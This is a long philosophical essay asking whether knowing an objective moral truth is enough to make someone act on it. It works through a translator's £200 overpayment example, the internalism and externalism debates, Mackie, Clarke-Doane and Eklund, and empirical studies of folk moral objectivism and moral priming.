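# Is knowing an objective moral truth enough to make an agent act on it?

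## The steps from a moral truth to an action

Moral motivation is the connection between judging that an act is right or wrong and having some inclination to act accordingly. Philosophers since Plato have disputed how close this connection is. Suppose that morality is objective, meaning that one set of moral standards is correct whatever people think of it, and that someone knows this and knows what the standards forbid. Everyday experience suggests that she may still do what they forbid. It is much harder to say at which step she can fail, and whether she then lacks some knowledge after all or lacks something that no knowledge could supply.

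According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a person who judges it right to do something usually has some motivation to do it, and if she changes her mind, her motivation changes too. Someone who thinks she must keep a promise rather than stop to help a stranger feels some pull towards keeping it. If she is persuaded that the stranger matters more, the pull shifts to helping the stranger. Plain factual beliefs do not motivate in this way. A person can believe that an antibiotic will cure her infection and feel no inclination to take it until she also wants to be well or judges that she ought to look after herself. Most philosophers take the regularity of moral motivation for granted, although a few, including David Copp, have doubted that it is so dependable.

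### Five states

A translator bills a client for £600, but the client pays £800 by mistake and has not noticed. The translator can return the extra £200 or keep it.

She may accept that one moral system is objectively privileged, which means that one set of moral standards is correct whatever attitude she or anyone else takes to it. This commits her to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks of them. (Some philosophers define realism more loosely, as the view that moral claims can be true or false and that some are true. The independence from opinion matters here, because the puzzle is about a truth that holds whether or not she cares for it.)

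Realism does not specify what the correct standards forbid, so an agent can accept it without believing that keeping the £200 is wrong. Such a moral belief can be true or false, like a belief about her bank balance. Non-cognitivists hold that sincere moral statements fundamentally express attitudes such as approval or desire, rather than beliefs. "Moral judgement" is the neutral term for whatever state of mind a sincere moral statement expresses.

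Thinking the act wrong may not settle the matter for her. Her rent is due, the client is rich, and he has paid her late for years. Her all-things-considered judgement is her view of what she ought to do after weighing these considerations along with the moral ones. An intention is a settled commitment to do something. It differs from a desire, since she can want to keep the money and still intend to return it. It also differs from a judgement, since she can judge it best to return the money without intending to, just as someone lying in bed can judge it best to get up without intending to.

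The last step is to refrain from keeping the money. To do that, she has to send it back by bank transfer, and any bank transfer can go wrong.

| She has got as far as | but not as far as | What this looks like |
|---|---|---|
| accepting that one moral system is objectively privileged | believing that keeping the £200 is wrong | She is sure that there is a correct answer about other people's mistakes, and thinks the answer is that clients must check their own payments. |
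| believing that keeping it is wrong | judging that, all things considered, she ought not to keep it | She thinks it wrong, and thinks that her overdue rent matters more this month. |
| judging that, all things considered, she ought not to keep it | intending not to keep it | She says that she ought to send it back, and means it. Asked when she will, she changes the subject. |
| intending not to keep it | refraining | She resolves to make the transfer on Friday. On Friday she spends the money. |

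These women fall short in different ways. The woman in the top row may simply have a false moral belief, which more argument might correct. The woman who puts her rent first is consistent by her own standards, unless moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, which is itself a substantial claim. The woman who changes the subject has nothing missing from her own view of the case. If she keeps the money freely and deliberately while still judging that she ought not to, philosophers call it akrasia, or weakness of will. Whether she is also irrational depends partly on whether rationality means having consistent attitudes or responding correctly to the reasons one has.

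People also do not always pass through the states in order. Many people believe that theft is wrong without ever having asked whether any moral system is objective. The translator might return the money only because she fears that the client's accountant will find the error. Or the bank might reverse the payment overnight, so that she ends up without the £200 even though she never refrained from keeping it.

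The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) distinguishes two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, and a motivating reason answers the question of why someone did it. In the accountant's case, the fact that the £200 belongs to the client is a normative reason to give it back, but it is not her motivating reason if she gives it back from fear of discovery. Asking whether knowing a moral truth is enough to make her act is therefore partly asking whether she can see a normative reason without it becoming her motivating reason.

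### Three theses called internalism

Philosophers who think that some of these gaps are impossible tend to call their view "internalism", but they use the word for at least three different claims.

Judgement internalism holds that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. If the translator sincerely judges that keeping the money is wrong, she must feel at least some pull towards returning it. Externalism about moral judgement denies this and holds that whether she feels the pull depends on something further, such as a desire to do right. The test case is the amoralist, who seems to make sincere moral judgements but is wholly unmoved by them.

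A separate claim concerns moral properties, the rightness or goodness that judgements are about. It holds that nothing could be good unless grasping it could motivate, so if someone fully grasps a thing and, other things being equal, is not motivated, the thing is not good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any such tie between a thing's normative status and motivation existence internalism. This claim and judgement internalism have different implications when a judgement is false. Suppose the client meant the £200 as a bonus but forgot to mention it, and the translator wrongly thinks she has no right to it. Judgement internalism implies that she has some motivation to send it back. The claim about properties implies nothing about her motivation, because there is no wrongness for her to grasp.

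Reasons internalism, which philosophers associate above all with Bernard Williams, holds that a person has a normative reason to do something only if it connects with something that could motivate her. For Williams, that means something in her present "motivational set", roughly her existing desires and concerns. On this view, the translator has no reason to return the money if returning it would serve nothing she cares about and no amount of sound deliberation would lead her from what she does care about to returning it. This view also ties a normative fact to motivation, but it makes the fact depend on what she is like, whereas anyone who believes in objective value will want her motivation to depend on the fact.

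Reasons internalism can be a problem for moral realists. On one version, she has a reason to return the money only if returning it would serve a desire she actually has. Moral rationalism, which some writers also call "reasons internalism", holds that if an act is wrong, there must be a reason not to do it. Together, these views imply that keeping the money is wrong for her only if returning it would serve some desire of hers. But most people think that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Hitler's order of genocide, which surely did not become permissible because it served his desires.

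The three claims cannot all be true. Philippa Foot rejected the claim that an act's wrongness always gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Gilbert Harman held that moral duties vary with the agent. Many others reject the desire-based account of reasons. Michael Smith takes a middle position and ties reasons to what a person would want if she had full information and had resolved the conflicts among her desires. He expects that everyone who did this would end up with the same desires. Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account but doubts that desires would converge, because what people want at the end of the process will depend on what they wanted at the start. A realist who relies on convergence is making a large and uncertain assumption about human (or at least rational) psychology.

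The strength of the motivation also matters. Judgement internalism, in its usual form, holds only that a moral judgement brings some motivation. That motivation may be too weak to outweigh the desire for £200, so a judgement internalist can accept every row of the table as possible. Overriding motivation is stronger than every contrary desire. Only a claim of overriding motivation would imply that the translator, having seen that the act is wrong, will try to send the money back, and the attempt could still fail if the bank's website were down.

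### Mackie's Plato and the argument from queerness

Plato made the overriding claim, at least on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1977 reading. Plato held that the Form of the Good is an eternal reality outside anyone's mind. Mackie took him to hold as well that whoever comes to know it will pursue it "by this knowledge alone, without any further motivation", and against any inclination to the contrary. On this reading, the philosopher-kings of the *Republic* can safely have unchecked power because their education has given them knowledge of the Forms.

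There are two claims here. The first is that knowledge of the Good moves a person without help from any desire or disposition she already has. The second is that this motivation always overrides any competing motive. If both were true of the translator, and she really saw that keeping the money was bad, the lower rows of the table would describe nobody who shared her knowledge. Anyone who kept the money must not have seen that keeping it was bad.

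Mackie thought that Plato had correctly described what objective values would have to be like, but that nothing in the world is like that. An objective good would need to have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone acquainted with it would seek it, whatever her desires. Mackie called such a thing "queer" because it would be unlike anything else that exists, and philosophers call this the argument from queerness. He also thought that people who make moral judgements mean to ascribe properties of exactly this kind. Their judgements describe the world and can be true or false, but since nothing has these properties, they are all false. This view is called the error theory of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral talk to talk of unicorns, which is meaningful even though unicorns don't exist.

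So Mackie used the alleged motivating power of moral knowledge to argue against moral truth. The more strongly knowledge of an objective value would have to motivate people, the less likely it is that such values exist. A realist can reply that moral facts need not move everyone who grasps them, whatever their circumstances and psychology. Someone may grasp a moral fact while irrational or weak-willed, or have a lasting motivational make-up that blocks the fact's influence. Even a realist who thinks that moral facts move every rational and unimpaired person can allow that other motives are sometimes stronger. Contemporary philosophers all seem to have rejected the claim that moral knowledge provides overriding motivation, and most no longer explain moral motivation by a power in the moral properties themselves.

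Christine Korsgaard is a partial exception to that last point. She shares Mackie's doubts about Platonic values, but she thinks the world does contain familiar entities that can tell us what to do and make us do it, namely people and other animals. In the overpayment case, the entity would be the client. Most philosophers, including many sympathetic to Kant, find this idea hard to grasp. It also hardly restores Plato's guarantee, since people often disregard one another.

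The realist's answer seems right, but it does not refute every argument for an error theory. Joyce argues that moral claims presuppose reasons that bind a person whatever she wants, and that there are no such reasons. His argument does not assume that anyone who sees the reasons will act on them, so the realist cannot answer it by giving up the claim that moral knowledge guarantees motivation. The realist must also accept that if the translator can see that keeping the money is wrong and still keep it, the moral fact cannot be the whole explanation when she does send it back.

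### What philosophers believe

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers on a hundred questions, and 1,785 of them completed the survey. Each figure below is the share who accept or lean towards a view. The figures for all respondents come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Those for metaethicists, the specialists in the nature of morality, come from the same survey, as reported in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

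| View | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.07% | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | 25.88% |
| Internalism about moral motivation | 41.01% | 41.18% |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 39.33% | 44.80% |

Realism has a clear majority in both groups, but the specialists are close to evenly split on motivation. Their percentages fit a group of about 220 people, in which externalists would outnumber internalists by eight, too small a difference to read much into. The trend is a little more informative. In the comparison with 2009 in PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, which uses a stricter way of counting, internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63% and externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%, overtaking internalism.

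The figures do not show how many metaethicists are both realists and internalists. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share lower than one might otherwise guess.

It is also not entirely clear how people understood the question, which read "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?" and came with no definitions. Of those who answered, 6.30% called it too unclear to answer and 11.69% were undecided. Another 356 people skipped it or said they did not know the issue well enough. Many internalists hold only the conditional view that a moral judgement motivates a person if she is, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. They could choose "internalism", as could someone who thinks moral judgements motivate everybody.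 Neither answer committed anyone to Plato's view that this motivation always overrides other motives.

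## From accepting an objectively true morality to believing an act is wrong

No moral system mentions the translator's £200. To get from the system to a belief about her own case, she needs to know some standard that bears on it, she needs the non-moral facts, and she has to decide how the words of the standard fit those facts. Suppose that the correct system forbids people to keep someone else's property without the owner's consent. Her reasoning then goes roughly like this:

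1. Keeping another person's property without consent is wrong.
2. The extra £200 is the client's property.
3. The client has not consented to her keeping it.
4. So keeping the £200 is wrong.

Accepting the system gives her at most the first line. A teacher or an argument may convince someone that there is one correct morality but leave her with only a sketchy idea of what it requires.

The second and third lines depend on the facts. If the client adds £200 to the last invoice of every year as a thank-you, the third line is false and she may keep the money. She can also know everything that happened and still be unsure. The client underpaid an earlier invoice by £60 and never made up the difference, so perhaps £60 of the money is already hers. He also typed the figure and pressed the button himself, which may or may not amount to consent. Words like "property" and "consent" are imprecise,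 and someone has to decide what they cover. People readily interpret such words in their own favour, but they also misinterpret them when they have nothing to gain.

How many facts an agent needs to judge an act depends on the moral system. She can apply a ban on lying if she knows what she believes and what she is about to say. A standard that requires the best consequences also requires her to predict them, which is sometimes impossible. The philosopher Frank Jackson describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which. If the right act is the one with the best outcome, Jill knows that it isn't prescribing A, because one of the other drugs would do better. Yet almost everyone thinks she should prescribe A.

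A defender of the standard can revise it to require whatever has the best prospects given Jill's evidence. Or he can distinguish two senses of "ought", one based on the facts and one on the evidence, but then he has to say which Jill should follow. Olle Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* (2023), argues that examples like Jackson's raise a question about what to do that differs from the question of what one ought to do. If he is right, a person can apply a true standard perfectly and still have to decide what to do.

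### Etiquette and authority

Suppose the translator applies the moral system correctly. She believes that the correct moral system forbids her to keep the money, and she still asks what to do. She may only be stalling, but the question can be serious.

An old rule of etiquette requires anyone who receives a formal invitation written in the third person to reply in the third person. The rule applies to the translator whether or not she likes it, but she can know this and still think she has no reason at all to follow it. Philippa Foot used this example in 1972 to argue that a rule may apply to people regardless of what they want without giving them any reason to obey it. She thought this might also be true of moral rules.

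Philosophers call a standard authoritative if it bears on what a person really ought to do, rather than what she ought to do by the rules of chess or formal correspondence. In *Explaining Practical Normativity*, Tristram McPherson distinguishes this practical "ought" from narrowly moral concepts such as "wrong". He notes that the practical "ought" is hard to identify just by pointing to familiar uses of the word. Most people assume that moral standards are authoritative and rules of etiquette are not, but showing this takes an argument.

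Someone who believes in an objectively privileged moral system has a view about what makes its standards correct, but she needs a further view about why she should follow them. The rules of etiquette, for example, could be easy to dismiss even if people had not made them up. If there were eternal facts about how to answer invitations, independent of anyone's opinion, the translator could look them up and still wonder why they should matter to her.

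*Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* (Hambly 2024) describes normative pluralists as denying that a person ever simply ought to do something. They think that every true "ought" claim is relative to a particular system or standpoint. On this view, morality requires the translator to return the £200, self-interest may recommend keeping it, and there is no further fact about which she ought to do. No fact could then make true an all-things-considered judgement of the kind described in the previous section. Most people in her position would find that hard to accept, because they think they are looking for a single answer.

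### Clarke-Doane's open question

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, thinks that even a single, authoritative answer to a moral question would leave open what to do. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) agrees with Timothy Williamson that people often state mind-independent truths about what is good or right and know many of them, but says this knowledge "does not settle what to do".

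The argument descends from one G. E. Moore made in 1903. Moore argued that a person can grant that a thing has any given descriptive property and still ask whether it is good. For instance, she can agree that an act would produce the most pleasure and still wonder whether that makes it good. Clarke-Doane extends the argument beyond descriptive properties. He quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it", and he takes "any" to include facts about what one ought to do.

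Clarke-Doane illustrates this in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* with a comparison to geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate holds in Euclidean geometry and fails in hyperbolic geometry. Mathematicians once argued over whether it was true, but both geometries describe good structures, so in pure mathematics the only question left is which structure one means. Suppose ethics is similar, with facts about what we ought to do and facts about what we ought* to do, where "ought*" is a rival notion with different verdicts. In some emergency, it would be true that we ought to kill one person to save five, and also true that we ought* not to. Both facts would be independent of anyone's opinion. A mathematician can accept the theorems of both geometries, but nobody can both kill the one person and spare him. Knowing that both claims are true therefore leaves open the practical question of whether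 to kill him.

Adding that "ought" is the one that really counts doesn't help. Clarke-Doane grants that, all things considered, we ought to kill the one, that we have most reason to do so, and that doing so would be rational. He also grants that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do. But equally, we ought* to be guided by what we ought* to do, so following each standard is correct by that same standard.

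He also gives the argument in a more formal version, which does not require anyone to believe that ethics is like geometry:

1. Suppose that knowing that we ought to kill the one settles, on its own, whether to kill him.
2. Then it also settles this in combination with the knowledge that we ought* not to kill him.
3. But a person who knows both things still has to decide which to follow, so the two together do not settle it.
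4. So knowing that we ought to kill the one does not settle it on its own.

Step 2 relies on weakening, the rule of logic that adding premises never makes a valid inference invalid. The rule holds for proofs but not for ordinary evidence, where a new fact can undermine a strong case, so the step assumes that "settling" is more like proof. A realist will probably find step 3 easier to attack. Anybody can invent a standard, for example that we "ought†" to do whatever would most please the oldest tortoise in the world. Learning that she ought† to keep the £200 wouldn't give the translator a new problem. The existence of facts about "ought*" isn't enough to make it the serious competitor that Clarke-Doane needs.

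Clarke-Doane's argument concerns deliberation, not weakness of will. The person he has in mind may be ready to act as soon as she decides what to do, but the facts have not settled that question for her. He therefore thinks externalism doesn't help the realist here, because it is a view about motivation.

### Rival communities and the problem of authority

Clarke-Doane takes the star notation from Matti Eklund, who discusses alternative normative concepts in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Two communities could each have a word that they use just as English speakers use "ought". They deliberate with it, criticise each other with it and generally do what they sincerely say they "ought" to do. But the two words pick out different properties, so one community truly says "we ought to kill the one" and the other truly says "we ought not to". Neither community has a false belief, yet they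 do opposite things. A realist will want to say that one of them is getting something wrong, but it is hard to say what if both speak the truth.

A realist might answer that one of the two properties is special, because it marks a deep division in nature while the other is an arbitrary grouping. Eklund replies by imagining two communities with slightly different concepts of tastiness. One community's concept happens to track a real chemical kind, because its members like whatever contains a certain element. Nobody would conclude that these people have better taste in food.

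Eklund himself explores a bolder reply, that there could not be two such communities. Perhaps a word's role in deciding what to do fixes what it refers to, so that any two words with that role refer to the same property. Clarke-Doane doubts that this would help the person who has to choose. Even if someone who knew everything about meaning told her which property her word "ought" refers to, she would still have to decide whether to kill the one.

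Shamik Dasgupta raises a related problem about authority. Suppose the realist says that "ought" is privileged over "ought*". If "privileged" is descriptive, Moore's original question returns. Clarke-Doane compares learning that "ought" is privileged in this sense to learning that it is brown. If "privileged" is normative, there will be a rival notion, privileged*, that applies to "ought*", and the person must choose between the two kinds of privilege. The same problem seems to arise for any special status the realist gives to the correct standard.

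The realist could also insist that there are no rival properties. Clarke-Doane replies that a person could still ask whether to consult the normative facts or go by the descriptive ones. This seems weaker than the rest of his case, because the rival properties made it plausible that the normative facts leave a choice open. Without them, he is mostly restating Blackburn's remark.

### Whether "why should I do what I should?" means anything

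The realists Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and David Enoch hold that a person who deliberates is looking for facts about reasons, or about what she ought to do. This suggests a short answer to Clarke-Doane: asking what to do is the same as asking what one ought to do. On this view, someone who knows that she ought, all things considered, to return the money already knows what to do. If she then asks "But why should I do what I should do?", she is not asking a further question.

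How good the realist's answer is depends on the sense of "should". When the translator asks why she should do what she morally should do, she uses the word in two senses. She is asking whether a moral requirement is authoritative, as she might ask about a rule of etiquette. That is a substantive question, and the realist's answer does not address it. If she uses "should" in the all-things-considered sense both times, the realist is surely right. The answer to "Should I do what I should do?" is yes, and an answer to "Why?" could only list the same reasons again.

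Clarke-Doane accepts this but denies that his own question contains a hidden "should". He asks whether to go by "ought" or by "ought*". Replying that we ought to go by "ought" doesn't help, since we also ought* to go by "ought*". He poses a dilemma for the claim that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. If "settling" names a factual relation, there will be a rival relation, settling*, and one can ask whether to settle the matter or settle* it. If calling a matter settled expresses a practical commitment, the regress stops, but then an attitude or an intention has settled the question, as non-cognitivists have always said.

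The second half of this dilemma is less of a problem for the realist than it seems. Settling a question can mean answering it or ending deliberation about it. A realist can say that the fact answers the question and the intention ends the deliberation. Belief works similarly. A juror may see that the evidence overwhelmingly supports a guilty verdict and still have to form the belief that the defendant is guilty, but we wouldn't conclude that the evidence left the question open.

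The same argument could be made about evidence. One could define a relation, support*, that holds between the evidence and a conclusion other than the one it supports, then ask the juror whether to believe what the evidence supports or what it supports*. Clarke-Doane says that his argument covers every kind of "ought", including the "ought" of belief, so he would presumably accept this result. Others may doubt the argument because it leaves a competent juror not knowing what to believe.

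The realist still has to explain why "ought*" is not a serious rival to "ought", and some realists can do this more easily than others. Scanlon holds that a way of talking is true by its own standards if it is well defined, coherent, and consistent with other domains such as science. Talk of reasons* could pass that test as easily as talk of reasons. Enoch, who is also a realist, has objected to Scanlon's view on this point. A realist who says that "ought" and "ought*" differ because people care about one and not the other is appealing to an attitude, which concedes a good deal to Clarke-Doane.

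The realist is right that a person who knows what she ought to do, all things considered, has no further reason or fact to discover. Clarke-Doane is also right that she still has to commit herself. Whether she could understand her own verdict without committing herself is a question about the mind, which neither side can settle by studying what "ought" refers to.

### A duty to make helium

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the stranger possibility that everyone should, all things considered, make as much helium as possible. In this scenario, people have proved the result and understand it fully. They haven't misread the standard or missed a fact, but making helium still appeals to no one.

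They might shrug and go on with their lives. Or they might set to work out of duty, try to raise their children to like helium, or look for a way to change their own desires. In the example, the dutiful workers already understand everything there is to understand, so they can't be trusting that there is something good about helium they have yet to grasp.

Some realists accept that such a case is possible, because they think a truth about what people should do may be as remote from their concerns as a table of baseball averages. They can add that the fault lies with the people, who ought to try to correct their motives. Other realists think that anyone who fully understood why helium was good would come to want it. This view is more attractive, but its defenders have to explain how learning a fact could change what a person cares about, whatever she cared about before, and nobody has a worked-out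 account of how that happens. An anti-realist can rule the case out by tying what a person should do to what she would care about if she understood everything. But then, if someone cared only about causing pain and still did so once she understood everything, she should cause pain.

The helium example is hard to take entirely seriously, partly because it is difficult to imagine a proof that helium is the highest good that didn't also show what was attractive about helium. Moral philosophers test their theories against intuitions that come from ordinary human concerns, so they are unlikely to conclude that helium is the highest good, even if it is. But a realist who holds that moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks cannot easily rule out that it differs greatly from present opinion. Risberg rests his final argument on the possibility that the normative truths are dramatically different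 from what people take them to be.

A mild form of the helium case could occur in ordinary life. An argument might convince someone that eating meat is wrong, even though she cannot feel anything wrong with it. She has moved from a general theory to a moral belief, but she holds that belief much as she might hold one about the distance to the sun.

### Moral beliefs without a privileged system

Most people who think that theft is wrong did not derive that belief from a theory. Clarke-Doane suspects that people can decide what to do without knowing any normative facts. To decide whether to help a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning, that she can help and that he will die if she doesn't, but not that it would be good to help. Bernard Williams said that someone who stops to consult a moral principle in such an emergency has "one thought too many". Sarah McGrath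 similarly suggests that people may reason directly from the underlying reasons to a decision, and that moral theory is used afterwards to explain why it was the thing to do.

Some philosophers make moral judgements while denying that any moral system is privileged. A relativist can say that keeping the £200 is wrong and mean that it is wrong by the standards of her society, or by standards that she and her listeners share. Blackburn, a quasi-realist, holds that moral claims fundamentally express attitudes, and tries to show that people who accept this can still speak of moral truth and mistakes as everyone else does. There is no reason to think that the anti-realists in the 2020 survey of philosophers are less sure than their colleagues that torture is wrong.

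Philosophers used to assume that ordinary people regard morality as objective. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reviews several dozen psychological studies that test this assumption. In the most influential one, from 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that another person disagreed with them about a moral statement, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken. Most participants treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective, but not the permissibility of research on embryonic stem cells. Almost 30% of all responses to the question about disagreement were ones that Goodwin and Darley counted as subjectivist. The share was almost 50% when they asked instead whether the statements were true, false, or a matter of opinion or attitude.

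In later studies with the same measures, participants themselves sorted the statements into moral and non-moral ones. Among the statements they mostly called moral, the share of participants who treated a statement as objective ranged from 5% to 85%. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) designed new questions that offered more kinds of anti-realism. Participants favoured some form of anti-realism in 87% of responses to the abstract questions and 92% of responses to the concrete ones.

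These figures need some caution, because questions about the nature of morality easily confuse people. Goodwin and Darley counted "It could be that you are mistaken, and the other person is correct" as a subjectivist answer, but a realist who thinks she may have missed the moral truth could well choose it. The answers may also reflect what people want others to think of them. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, found that participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and saw objectivists as more morally serious. They suggest that people may call an issue objective or relative partly to show whether they will tolerate disagreement. Their last experiment gave this only limited support. Participants were told that they would be evaluated by someone who agreed or disagreed with them, and this did not change their answers.

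Even if many of the questions were bad, the evidence shows that many people hold firm moral beliefs about particular acts without a settled belief that one moral system is objectively privileged. Few people who called stem cell research a matter of opinion would have said they had no moral view of it. So accepting an objectively privileged system is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing that an act is wrong.

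### Does believing in moral objectivity change behaviour?

Accepting an objectively true morality might still affect how a person acts. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong as a matter of fact may take the wrongness more seriously than someone who regards it as a local convention. In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) tried to test this with requests for charity.

In their first experiment, Durwin worked as a street canvasser near subway stations in Boston for an organisation that helps poor children. He spoke to 138 people who stopped. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 of them a question that favoured realism, whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever one is from. He asked 45 others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, "so there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". He asked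 the remaining 47 neither question. People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups, which hardly differed from each other.

Durwin knew which question he had asked each person, and the script had him try to persuade anyone who refused at first, so he could have unintentionally pushed one group harder. Young and Durwin report that canvassers who did not know the hypothesis found the same basic pattern, which somewhat reduces this concern. Still, the groups were small.

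In the second experiment, which took place online, Young and Durwin paid 200 people $0.11 each and asked how much of a hypothetical $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The realist question was the same as before. The antirealist question now ended with the claim that it is up to each person to discover his or her own moral truths. A control group answered a question about the benefits of online studies. Young and Durwin dropped participants who disagreed with their question or did not finish, which left 191.

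| Opening question | Participants | Average amount out of $20 | Would give something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 74 | $9.86 | 59 (80%) |
| Antirealist | 58 | $7.32 | 52 (90%) |
| About online studies | 59 | $6.17 | 53 (90%) |

The realist group named a higher average sum than the antirealist group, although the difference was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04). The last column is odd because the realist question seemed to turn more people into donors on the street, but online slightly fewer people in the realist group were willing to give anything. That online difference could easily be chance. The higher online average went with a larger share of people who offered the full $20. Both results count in favour of the hypothesis, but they are different effects.

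We also don't know how the questions affected people. All but one of the passers-by agreed with whatever Durwin asked them, and so did 195 of the 200 people online. So the experiments compared people who had just agreed with a realist-sounding sentence to people who had just agreed with an antirealist-sounding one, rather than convinced realists to convinced antirealists. Most participants would probably have agreed with both sentences. Young and Durwin acknowledge that their design could not measure what participants believed beforehand. They propose that the realist question made people more sensitive to punishment or to their own self-image, or made them feel that they shared a morality with the children. Another possible explanation, at least in the street, is that people found it embarrassing to walk away after telling a canvasser that some things are simply right.

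Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak published a companion result on dishonesty in 2013. According to Pölzler and Wright's summary, participants primed with objectivism were less likely than those primed with subjectivism to cheat in a lottery or to say they would be willing to steal. The two teams thus found effects in the same direction for different kinds of behaviour. This is more encouraging than a single result, but such a pattern can also arise when journals prefer positive findings.

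No independent team appears to have repeated Young and Durwin's experiments. Pölzler and Wright think the research on what people believe about objectivity has held up reasonably well, including the finding that objectivists are less tolerant of people who disagree with them. They are less confident about studies that tried to shift people's views with reminders of religion, death or disgust. Those studies use techniques similar to Young and Durwin's, though they treat views about objectivity as the effect rather than the cause.

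Moral priming in general has a poor record. In one famous experiment, students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than other students when they had the chance to cheat. Researchers later ran 25 direct replications with 5,786 participants. In the 19 replications used in their main analysis, people who had received the moral reminder claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Young and Durwin had cited the original experiment as evidence that moral reminders improve behaviour, and had suggested that these might work by making people think of morality as real.

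Research on belief in free will is a useful comparison, since psychologists had made similar claims about the moral benefits of that belief. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* reports four studies suggesting that they are not. The measures seem to have been adequate, since people who cared more about being moral were also more generous in three of the four studies and cheated less in all three that measured cheating.

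An explicit question from a canvasser is a stronger intervention than a subtle cue, so the failures elsewhere don't show that Young and Durwin's effect isn't real. The effect is probably either much smaller than a doubling of donors or absent. Even a reliable effect would concern giving to poor children, which nearly everyone already thinks is good. Young and Durwin expect realism to strengthen whatever moral beliefs a person has, and they mention researchers who connect realism with suicide bombing. A better test would measure people's views about objectivity well in advance, ask for real money, and include causes on which the participants disagree.

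## Can a moral belief motivate without a separate desire?

Suppose the translator believes that keeping the £200 is wrong. If this belief works like her belief that her bank opens at nine, she can be right and still need a separate desire to motivate her to return the money.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston, Michael Smith presented this as a conflict between three claims and called it "the moral problem". Slightly simplified, the claims are:

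1. Cognitivism: moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Judgement internalism: moral judgements necessarily bring some motivation.
3. The Humean theory of motivation: belief alone never motivates, and a distinct desire is always needed.

Each is plausible on its own. People argue for their moral judgements and call other people's mistaken, as they do with beliefs. It would be strange for the translator to say that keeping the money was wrong but that this did not motivate her at all. Her belief about the bank's opening hours seems to motivate her only when she wants something from the bank.

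Together, though, the claims imply that anyone who has a certain belief must also have a certain desire. Smith, following David Hume, thinks this is impossible. If a belief and a desire are distinct states, a person can have one without the other. So at least one of the claims must be false, or true only in a weaker form.

| Position | Claim it gives up | Some defenders | What they think about the translator |
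|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | Moral judgements are beliefs | A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, Allan Gibbard | Judging that it is wrong to keep the money already involves being against keeping it. |
| Externalism | Moral judgements necessarily motivate | Philippa Foot, Peter Railton | She has the belief, and it will move her if she also wants to do what is right. |
| Anti-Humeanism | Motivation always needs a distinct desire | Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Mark Platts | Her belief can move her by itself, or can give her the desire she needs. |

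Externalists attribute the usual link between moral judgement and motivation to upbringing, which gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to live up to them. In 1989 Smith also listed T. M. Scanlon as an externalist, but by 1998 Scanlon had rejected the Humean theory instead.

Smith tries to keep all three claims by weakening internalism. He holds that someone who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. For Smith, the belief that an act is right is roughly a belief about what one would want under ideal conditions. If the translator believes that she would want to return the money under those conditions but has no desire to return it, her attitudes don't fit together. The belief and the desire are still distinct, so she can have one without the other. Smith therefore avoids the contradiction, but his view guarantees motivation only for people who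 are rational in this respect.

### The Humean theory

According to the Humean theory, people act because they want something and believe that the act will help them get it. Someone who wants a drink and believes that a vending machine will give her one puts in her coins. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, she would keep her money.

The theory doesn't imply that people are selfish or that they enjoy whatever they do. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, distinguishes a narrow sense of "desire" from a broad one that covers any desire-like attitude. Donald Davidson's list of such attitudes includes urges, economic prejudices, social conventions and "a great variety of moral views". In the broad sense, the translator can desire to return the money even if she does so reluctantly.

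One argument for the Humean theory is that people who share a moral belief can differ in motivation. Suppose two people believe that contributing to famine relief is a duty, but one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to. If the belief were enough to motivate, it should have motivated both. Anti-Humeans reply that the two must differ in some other belief, or that the second person has a contrary motive strong enough to hide the effect. Testing this reply would require two people who were alike in every other belief and motive, and it is hard to see how anyone could find them.

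*Humean Moral Motivation* (2013) offers two arguments from biology. The first is that other primates help members of their own species, which a combination of beliefs and desires can explain. Since humans and other primates share ancestors, we should prefer a theory on which human moral motivation developed from something similar. The second appeals to Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an organism with a special mental mechanism when a simpler one could produce the same behaviour. These arguments give some reason to think that desires motivate much of our moral behaviour. But the dispute is about whether moral judgements can motivate without a separate desire, and there is little sign that other primates make moral judgements.

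### Direction of fit

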